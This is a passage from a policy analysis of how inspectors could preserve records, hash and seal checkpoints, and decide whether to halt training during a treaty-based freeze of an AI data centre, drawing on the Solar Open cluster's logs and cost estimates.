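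Honestly kept records also contain discrepancies, sometimes only because the figures count different things. For roughly the same period, Lablup reports 23 abnormal endings of training runs, 17 failure events, 21 failures of individual nodes and 14 times when the cluster went down, and all four numbers can be right. Lablup also says failed restarts took up 35 GPU-hours, or 2.7% of training time. But 2.7% of 1,294 hours of training is 35 hours for the whole cluster, or nearly 17,000 GPU-hours, so the unit is evidently a mistake. In a suspect's files, a mistake like this could look like an attempt to hide a training run.

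Inspectors can't tell from a mismatch alone whether cheating, a software bug or a stray cosmic ray caused it, which Cankaya calls the attribution problem. If they excuse every mismatch as a malfunction, cheating becomes safer, but if they treat every bug as a violation, the treaty soon collapses. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system in advance to learn which false alarms are common, and to agree on steps of further disclosure that end in a finding of either error or malice. Nobody will have run such tests at an undeclared site, so inspectors there would do better to ask for a third record than to draw a conclusion from a single mismatch.

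### Records that other people hold

The surest way to get an independent record is to ask someone other than the operator. The electricity utility has meter readings. A cloud provider has its customer's bills, and the customer may have logs of the jobs it ran. A chip supplier should know which GPUs it delivered and which came back for repair. A storage supplier may know how much capacity it sold and, if it provides remote support, perhaps how full the system is.

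The Solar Open cluster shows why these parties matter. Lablup could see write requests waiting in a queue, but it had no measurements from the storage side, so it could not tell whether the delay arose in the nodes, the network or the storage system. Records from the storage system could have helped settle that. In an inspection, the same records would show whether the data had arrived, without relying on the nodes that reported sending it.

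The five organizations behind the cluster fed their measurements into one shared monitoring system. This gives inspectors a convenient common timeline, but it also puts everyone's evidence in one database, so a freeze should cover each organization's original records as well as the combined set. The operator should have to commit to its own account before it learns what the others have handed over, or it could adjust that account to match theirs.

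How much the outside records add depends on who is cheating. If a company is hiding a training run from its own government, the local utility has little reason to help hide it. Cankaya assumes a harder case, in which a government and all its domestic companies work together, so only foreign custodians count as outsiders. The Solar Open cluster was in South Korea, but NVIDIA and VAST Data are American companies, so people running a Korean cover-up might not have had access to some of the cluster's records.

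People at these companies also know things that aren't in any log. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programs to work well. Harack and colleagues are more doubtful where the stakes are high, because a state can give the sensitive work to loyal staff and keep everyone else away from the inspectors. It is harder for a state to keep inspectors from talking to engineers at foreign suppliers.

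### How much there is to copy

Preserving telemetry costs little. The Solar Open cluster's readings for 55 days took up 126 GB, which fits on a USB stick. A site with 100,000 GPUs that took the same readings would produce about 25 TB in the same time. Taking every reading once a second instead of every 30 seconds would produce about 14 TB a day before compression, but inspectors need only a small share of the 751 measurements every second.

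Checkpoints take far more space. During the main phase, the cluster saved them at a rate of about 10.8 a day. At 1.3 TB each, they would add 14 TB a day if the operator deleted none. The storage system had about 1,290 TB free at the end of Lablup's measurements, enough for roughly three months. An operator with that much room could comply with a hold on checkpoints throughout an ordinary inspection without buying more drives.

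Copying the data to separate storage takes longer. The table assumes a connection running at full speed:

| What to copy | Size | At 10 gigabits a second | At 100 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 days of telemetry, 504 GPUs | 126 GB | Under 2 minutes | 10 seconds |
| The same for 100,000 GPUs | 25 TB | 5.6 hours | 33 minutes |
| The latest checkpoint and ten pairs | 27 TB | 6 hours | 36 minutes |
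| Everything in storage | 963 TB | 9 days | 21 hours |

The cluster's storage could easily keep up with either connection, since it delivered an average of 151 GB a second when a job was loading. The receiving drives are more likely to cause a delay, and for the last row someone would have to bring nearly a petabyte of them. The operator could instead duplicate everything within the existing system, but this would use up most of the free space, leaving room for only about 23 more days of checkpoints. It would also leave both copies under the operator's control. It makes more sense to copy the telemetry, the logs and a selection of checkpoints, and hold the rest where it is.

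### Fingerprinting the files

A hash can protect even the files that nobody has time to copy. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, commonly 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single character of the file gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches. An operator can therefore fix the contents of its files without showing them to anyone:

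1. The operator lists every file under the hold, with its size and date. If a log is still growing, it takes a snapshot first.
2. It calculates the hash of each file.
3. It sends the hashes to the inspectors, who note when they arrived. The operator keeps the files.
4. Days or months later, the inspectors choose a file and ask for it.
5. They calculate its hash themselves and compare it with the one they received.

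If the hashes match, nobody has altered the file since the operator calculated the first hash. In Cankaya's design for monitored data centers, an operator that can't produce a matching file fails the challenge. A freeze could use the same rule, with an exception for documented hardware faults.

The hashes would take up only about 8 MB, even if each of the 480 training GPUs had written one file for each of the 523 checkpoints, or about 251,000 files in all. Reading the files is the slow part. At the speed they reached when loading a job, all 60 training nodes could read 963 TB in under two hours, but the operator might not want to interrupt training for it. The three spare nodes would need about a day and a half at the same speed per node. Hashes of the logs can reach the inspectors within minutes, and those of the older checkpoints would follow later.

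A hash alone may not hide the contents of a very short record. If a file contained only the number of GPUs in a job, inspectors could hash every plausible number until one matched. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number to the record before hashing it and revealing the random number only with the record. Harack and colleagues also suggest using several hash functions in parallel, so that a forger would have to defeat all of them.

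Inspectors can check a random sample of files instead of opening every one. According to Cankaya, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad item if 1% of the items are bad, and 100 checks have a 63% chance. These figures hold for a thousand files or a billion. Random checks are much less likely to find an altered file if there is only one, so inspectors should also check the files that matter most.

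A hash can't show that a file is true, because an invented job list will match its hash as long as nobody changes it. A hash also can't reveal a file that the operator left off the list of files. The comparisons with other records help with both problems. For example, the file sizes on the list should add up to roughly the space in use, so if they total 700 TB on a system with 963 TB in use, inspectors should ask about the other 263 TB. The network devices in Cankaya's design would also keep out false entries, but only for data sent after their installation.

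### Sealed copies

Hashing shows that a file has been deleted but doesn't restore it. An operator that would rather fail a challenge than reveal a model could still destroy the model. For the most important files, inspectors therefore need a copy that the operator can't delete.

The copy can stay on site. Inspectors could watch the operator write it to new drives, check a few of the hashes, and lock the drives in a cage with a seal from each party and a camera on the door. This would also comply with the MIRI draft's rule that inspectors at a monitored run may not take data or storage devices away. Drives kept on site could still burn or be seized, but anyone who seized them would have to break the seals and do so openly.

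Encryption can further protect a sealed copy. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme in which hardware encrypts outgoing data with one key from each side, so that neither can read it alone. If the sealed copy were encrypted this way, inspectors who stole the drives couldn't read the weights, and the operator couldn't secretly open the copy to change it. The operator could still refuse to supply its key, so the treaty should treat a refusal like a missing file.

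### The secrecy objection

Many operators would object to all of this even if they had broken no rules. A checkpoint contains the model, which may be the most valuable thing the company owns. Logs can include customers' names and requests, and a military site would have more secrets to protect. Even for Solar Open, an openly documented project, Lablup published only summary statistics and withheld the raw data for contractual and confidentiality reasons.

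States have obstructed inspections for similar reasons. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who hindered UN weapons inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. They also name the risk to trade secrets as one of the main reasons the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system. A freeze that required operators to hand over everything at once would probably meet the same resistance.

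But preserving a record is different from disclosing it. An operator can hash and seal a checkpoint on the first day without anyone outside the company seeing a single weight. The two sides can then argue about access while the evidence is safe. Disclosure could go in stages, and stop as soon as the inspectors' questions have answers:

1. The operator gives the hashes, with the type and size of each file.
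2. It gives daily totals, such as GPU-hours, energy and bytes written.
3. It shows individual job records and detailed telemetry for the periods in dispute, without customers' names.
4. A machine that both sides trust analyzes the checkpoints and training data, and reports only whether they fit the operator's account.
5. Human experts examine whatever is still unresolved.

The operator has to prepare for the third stage when it calculates the hashes. If it hashes the whole job list as one file, it has to show the whole list to prove that one line is genuine, and it can't remove a customer's name because the hash would no longer match. Hashing each field of each record separately lets it reveal the hours and the nodes while keeping the name hidden.

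Even technical records can reveal sensitive information. Harack and colleagues cite work showing that power readings taken 1,000 times a second can leak data from a GPU, though they see no comparable danger in aggregated readings. Utility records can reveal how a country's grid is built. The inspectors' questions may also reveal what their intelligence agencies already know.

The fourth stage is the hardest to build. Cankaya proposes at least three small clusters inside the operator's data center, with no connection to outside networks. The operator trusts one, the inspectors trust another, and a third party supplies the last. All three receive the same files and run the same checks, and a result leaves the room only if all three produce it. Inspectors can learn something even from an error message, so Cankaya wants a limit on how many errors are acceptable. Harack and colleagues prefer a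 jointly controlled data center in a neutral country. Each side might insist on being able to wipe the machines there in an emergency, so that building should never hold the only copy of the evidence.

CIVET, a system for examining nuclear warheads, is a partial precedent. It analyzed radiation measurements with jointly developed software on simple hardware and showed inspectors only a pass or a fail. But a checkpoint is much harder to analyze than a radiation reading. Cankaya notes that arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The three clusters are meant to avoid that problem, since each side has to trust only its own. Some current AI chips can run code on data that stays hidden from both sides, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that they are secure enough against a determined state.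 Harack and colleagues think construction of a neutral data center could begin right away, though they concede that some of its security problems have no publicly known robust solution.

Sealed checkpoints may therefore have to wait a long time for a machine that can examine them. That delay is acceptable for checking whether a country broke the treaty last spring, but not if a model already in use may be dangerous. In an emergency, the two sides could have human experts examine the checkpoints instead, which would require no new technology. Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine their source code in tightly controlled rooms. Harack and colleagues suggest that the experts could report a single yes or no for each question, perhaps by raising a flag that both sides can see from outside the building. Because the experts would remember what they saw, Harack and colleagues also consider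 banning them from working for any government or major AI company for some years or, in the most extreme cases, having them live in isolation.

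## What it costs to halt the jobs

An operator can hold, copy and seal every record while its chips keep working. A halt stops some or all of that work, and at a large site it is by far the most expensive part of a freeze. Whether a halt is worth the money depends on which jobs stop, for how long, and what inspectors learn from it that they would not learn from the records alone.

### Three kinds of halt

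| Halt | What stops | What it adds to a hold |
|---|---|---|
| No new jobs | Nothing at first, but nodes go idle as their jobs end | Inspectors find the jobs that were running at the request, and no new job can overwrite old files |
| Training halt | Every job that changes a model's weights | The model stays at a known step, and inspectors can see what load remains without the run |
| Full halt | Everything, including inference | Inspectors can open servers and copy drives while nothing changes |

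The rule against new jobs is useful because cleanup often runs as a job. The scheduler can launch a script that deletes old checkpoints or a new run that saves to the same directory.

The rule appears to waste little computing time, but only if crashed jobs may restart. At the Solar Open cluster's failure rate, a ban on restarts would leave the main run idle for, on average, about four and a half hours of a 24-hour wait. Lablup cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure roughly every 30 minutes, so the same ban would probably stop a run of that size within an hour. It seems better to allow a restart if the job uses the same code and settings and loads the latest checkpoint. The operator can use hashes to show that a restart meets these conditions.

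A training halt can also test for hidden runs, which are hard to see while a larger declared run is active. Once the declared run stops, traffic on the GPU network should fall to almost nothing, and power should fall to what the idle nodes and the declared inference would draw. If either stays higher, something else is running. The test works only if the fast logging continues through the stop.

Someone also has to decide which jobs count as training, which is difficult because the generation stage of reinforcement learning looks like inference. Scher and Thiergart think temporary access to the operator's code would make the two easier to tell apart. Their proposed limit on the links between groups of chips would remove the need to classify jobs, and they expect it to require only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code. In a halt, the operator could switch off the InfiniBand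 ports between nodes and leave each node intact. Solar Open fits on two GPUs, so its users would still get answers, but no 60-node job could run. A single node could still train, though at Solar Open's training speed per node it would need four weeks to reach even the MIRI draft's approval threshold of 10²² FLOP. Models too large for one node would need small groups of connected nodes, which would make cheating easier.

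A full halt adds the least. It lets inspectors read serial numbers inside the servers and see how much power the building draws with every declared machine off, which may expose undeclared ones. But inspectors have to be on site for most of this, so there is little reason to demand a full halt on the first day.

### The price of idle chips

The direct cost of stopping a training run is

cost = chips × hourly price × (length of halt + reload time + work lost since the last checkpoint)

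On the Solar Open cluster, reloading took a median of 31 minutes across 20 restarts, and the 23 abnormal endings lost an average of 0.98 hours of work each. Together, that is about an hour and a half per interruption.

The hourly price is less certain. Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, gives two figures for renting a B200 in early December. Ornn, which publishes an index of GPU rents, has $8.92 an hour, up from $6.38 three months earlier. The research firm SemiAnalysis has $6.62, up from $5.52. The table uses both as a range:

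| Length of halt | 504 GPUs | 100,000 GPUs | Share of the cost that is idle time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | $25,000 to $34,000 | $5.0 to $6.7 million | 80% |
| 24 hours | $85,000 to $115,000 | $17 to $23 million | 94% |
| 7 days | $570,000 to $760,000 | $112 to $151 million | 99% |
| 30 days | $2.4 to $3.2 million | $480 to $640 million | Nearly all |

Reloading and lost work together cost the small cluster $5,000 to $6,700 per halt, however long the halt lasts. After an hour and a half, idle time costs more than both combined, and it soon costs far more, so the way to reduce the cost is to shorten the halt. At the same prices, all the GPU-hours of the Solar Open jobs would cost $5.4 to $7.2 million. A one-day halt would add under 2% to that, and a week-long halt about 10%.

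The figures for short halts at the larger site are probably too high. A cluster that failed every 30 minutes and took 31 minutes to reload would make little or no progress, so a run of that size must recover much faster, and save far more often, than Solar Open did. Correcting for this would barely change the figure for a week-long halt.

Market rent is also only a rough measure of what an operator loses. It is accurate if a paying customer would otherwise have used the chips, and in late 2026 that was in dispute. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. But the indexes in the Ukrainian article show rents well above those of early September, and Ornn saw only a one-time dip when the new US limits on remote access arrived. The same halt would have cost 28% less at Ornn's price three months earlier, so any compensation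 rule should specify the date of the price as well as its source. The operator saves little on electricity, since 860 kW at an assumed 10 cents per kWh costs $86 an hour, compared with more than $3,300 an hour in rent.

### Getting a run going again

The formula's 31 minutes apply only if the restart works. On the Solar Open cluster it often didn't. Lablup studied 21 gaps between training sessions. The median downtime was 1.9 hours in the four that ended with an automatic restart and 3.3 hours in the 17 where people had to step in. The longest of those 17 lasted 53 hours, since some failures came at night or on a weekend. At the rents above, 53 hours on 504 GPUs cost $177,000 to $238,000, about twice the cost of a one-day halt.

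Of 104 sessions that people started by hand, only 13 reached training. The automatic chains did somewhat better, with four successes out of 12, but each chain could try many times, so the comparison overstates their advantage. Three of the four successful chains needed only one retry. Of the eight that failed, three had trained before the first failure and never resumed, and five never started training. Most had software or network faults that a restart couldn't fix.

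Restarting after a halt is risky, but these numbers probably overstate the risk. Nearly all of those attempts followed a problem, whereas in a planned halt the run was healthy when it stopped and nobody has changed the code or settings since. The risk is greater if the operator also switches the servers off. Some may not come back, and a cluster with three spare nodes could not run a 60-node job if it lost more than three. Lablup also found that some restarts reused data still in memory from the previous session, but servers that have been switched off have to read everything from storage again. If a halt may last for days, it is safer to stop the jobs and leave the machines on.

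An operator can hardly object to the stop itself, because large training runs stop often. Meta's Llama 3 run in 2024 had 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, according to Han and colleagues. GPU failures made up 58.7% of the unexpected interruptions. Overall, the run stopped unexpectedly about once every 51,000 GPU-hours. Solar Open, a newer project, had an abnormal ending about once every 27,000 GPU-hours. Its B200 GPUs were new hardware then, and the two projects may have counted stops differently, but there is no sign here that stops are becoming rare.

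Slow components also delay jobs. Lablup cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs in which 59% of large jobs had a component that slowed them down, and those jobs finished about 35% late on average. For a job that should take two months, that is a delay of three weeks. A developer who plans for such delays can absorb an inspection that stops the run for a day, but a month-long halt would exceed that allowance.

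### What a careless halt destroys

There are several ways to stop a job, and the more drastic ones destroy more.

| Action | What disappears |
|---|---|
| Kill the training program | The weights and optimizer state in GPU memory, with all progress since the last checkpoint |
| Remove its container | Files the program wrote inside the container, temporary volumes and often the logs |
| Restart the server | Checkpoints waiting in host memory, cached training data, some network counters |
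| Cut power to the rack | All of the above on every server in the rack, including backup copies that the servers hold for one another |

The last row matters for newer checkpoint systems. The prototype that Han and colleagues built keeps both in-memory copies of its newest checkpoints in the same rack, because single servers fail much more often than whole racks. That is sensible for ordinary failures, but an inspector who has the racks switched off one at a time would erase both copies, leaving only the older full checkpoint in remote storage. Cutting the power can also lock encrypted drives if the key was only in memory.

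A safer order would be this:

1. Suspend automatic deletion. Otherwise the checkpoint that the operator saves for the halt may push out an older one.
2. Save a full checkpoint, including the optimizer state, and wait until all of it has reached shared storage.
3. Copy what exists only on the nodes: logs, temporary volumes, checkpoints in memory, network counters, and the list of running programs.
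4. Stop the training program, but leave its containers in place and the servers on.
5. Switch servers off only if inspectors need them off, and only after checking the saved copies.

The second step took Solar Open 18 to 32 seconds. If the program stops as soon as the save is complete, the lost work in the cost formula falls almost to zero, which saves the small cluster $3,300 to $4,400. The third step may take longer, and if training continues during it, the operator should save again just before the stop.

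A checkpoint contains only what the training program is written to save. To see everything a GPU was doing, inspectors would need an image of its memory. NVIDIA's cuda-checkpoint utility, available since 2024, suspends a program's work on the GPU and moves the contents of GPU memory to the server's main memory. A Linux tool called CRIU can then write the whole program to disk and restart it later. The eight GPUs of a Solar Open node had a total of 1,536 GB of memory and the node had about 2,200 GB of main memory, so the contents would fit, with little room to spare.

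Suspending 60 nodes is harder than suspending one because they all have to stop at a consistent point, and because part of the state of an InfiniBand connection is in the network adapter, where a tool that saves only programs and GPU memory would miss it. Even if every program stopped cleanly, the communication software might treat the long pause as a failure when the job resumed. The images would also have to include the 92 TB of memory on the 480 training GPUs, which is about 70 times the size of a checkpoint. At the average speed of a checkpoint save, the cluster would need 38 minutes to write that memory to storage.

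It would be more practical to use the checkpoint to restart the run, and to take memory images from a few nodes that inspectors choose at random. An image could reveal a program the operator hadn't declared. Scher and Thiergart describe secure processors, attached to AI chips, that would save such snapshots and compare them with the declared work. They think one version could be ready in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips. Until then, the snapshots depend on the operator's own software, which a dishonest operator could have altered.

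### Users and the power grid

A training halt mostly hurts the developer, but a full halt also hurts people who have nothing to do with the dispute. If a company serves its users from five equal data centers and one stops, the other four must each carry a quarter more load. They can do that only if they were running at 80% of capacity or less. If they were busier than that, users wait longer or get no answer, and some may be hospitals or emergency services. In a rented data center, a full halt would also stop the jobs of customers with no connection to the suspected run, so the order should name nodes rather than a building.

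If inference keeps running during the halt, an operator could use it to hide forbidden work. As a safeguard, at the start of the halt the operator could hash the weights of every model it serves. Inspectors could then pick servers at random and check that they still hold the same weights. This check would catch a model in training, but not one that only generates text for training another model.

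A large site can't simply switch off, because grid operators have to balance supply and demand from second to second. On July 10, 2024, a transmission line fault in Northern Virginia caused repeated voltage dips, and protective equipment at many data centers switched them to backup power. About 1,500 MW of demand left the grid almost at once. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability, reported that frequency and voltage both rose and that operators had to act to bring the voltage down. Nobody lost power as a result.

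Servers for 100,000 B200s can draw about 180 MW, not counting the cooling. If one such site stopped all at once, the drop in load would be about an eighth of that in the Virginia event. The risk grows if a freeze covers several sites in the same region, which is likely when inspectors suspect a run spread over several data centers.

In a planned halt, the operator can reduce the site's power gradually. At 10 MW a minute, shedding the 180 MW would take 18 minutes, which is short compared with a day-long halt. The equipment that smooths power swings during training could also make the drop more gradual. In 2025, engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA described batteries, software that gives GPUs extra work when their load drops, and limits in the GPU itself on how fast its power can change. The extra work looks like real computing in a power log, so the operator would have to record when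 it ran. If an operator says it can't stop for another six hours because of the grid, inspectors can ask the utility.

### What delay costs a developer

For a company in a race, lost time may matter more than lost rent. In November, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the company was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, although no incident had forced it to (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called such a delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

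So a frontier developer was willing to accept a delay six times as long as a one-week halt. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. The delay was one of several announcements that morning, so the rise is weak evidence that the delay itself didn't alarm investors.

The comparison is limited because Anthropic chose the date, and a company that postpones a run can use the chips for other work. A halt under a freeze comes without warning, in the middle of a run, and the chips have to stay idle. Leaving 100,000 B200s idle for six weeks would cost $670 to $900 million at the rents above, but nothing suggests that Anthropic left a cluster that size idle.

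People also disagree about whether delay is harmful. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and that companies should pause AI research and development as soon as possible. On that view, losing a week of training doesn't harm the public, though it still sets the developer back, particularly if its rivals keep training. Those rivals may therefore be tempted to accuse a competitor just to slow it down.

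Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, if a country abuses its right to a challenge inspection, the Executive Council can consider making it bear some of the costs. An AI treaty could go further and require compensation for the idle hours whenever an inspection finds nothing. The bill would be modest for a day at the 504-GPU cluster but would exceed $100 million for a week at the larger site, and a government that had to pay it might never ask for an inspection.

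### Whether to halt at all

The case for halting jobs depends largely on how fast a site can train. At Solar Open's final speed per GPU, 100,000 B200s starting from scratch would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under five and a half hours, so an entire forbidden run could start after the request and end before the inspectors arrived. The 480 GPUs that trained Solar Open would do only about 2% of that computation in a day. A site would need more than about 22,000 B200s to complete such a run during a 24-hour wait. If the two governments first spend five days exchanging explanations, the threshold drops to about 3,700.

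The case for halting a training run gets weaker as the run nears completion. If the run has done 95% of its training, the latest checkpoint is probably almost as capable as the final model would be, and it may already be over the limit. At that point, where the weights go matters more than preventing the last 5% of training.

Halting jobs does not keep the weights in the building, because copying a file takes a storage server and an outside connection but no GPUs. To prevent copying, the freeze would have to restrict the outside connection, which inference can often tolerate because text is small. Ten thousand people reading 50 tokens a second each, at four bytes a token, need only 2 MB a second. With outgoing traffic capped at that rate, copying out the 204 GB of Solar Open weights would take 28 hours, even if the copy used all the allowed traffic and users got no answers. A site with a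 million simultaneous users would need a cap a hundred times higher, and the weights could then be copied out in 17 minutes. The cap also would not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

A halt would also make forgery harder, because faking a convincing series of checkpoints requires running chips, but early hashes give much the same protection at almost no cost.

However, running jobs provide better evidence than stopped ones, because added recording can capture little after a halt. The accuser also knows least when it demands the halt. If every request automatically triggered an expensive halt, governments would be slow to request inspections and hosts would be quick to refuse them, and inspections would not deter anyone if governments were afraid to request them.

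The default for most sites should therefore be a hold with added recording, plus a cap on outgoing traffic wherever the site can work with one. A training halt is justified from the first hours, once the jobs have saved a checkpoint, at any site large enough to complete a forbidden run during the wait. At smaller sites, a halt should follow if the operator breaks the hold, refuses the added recording or can't explain where its chip-hours are going. Any halt should expire after a fixed number of days unless the inspectors ask to extend it. Otherwise, a dispute between host and accuser over access could leave an innocent operator's chips idle for months.
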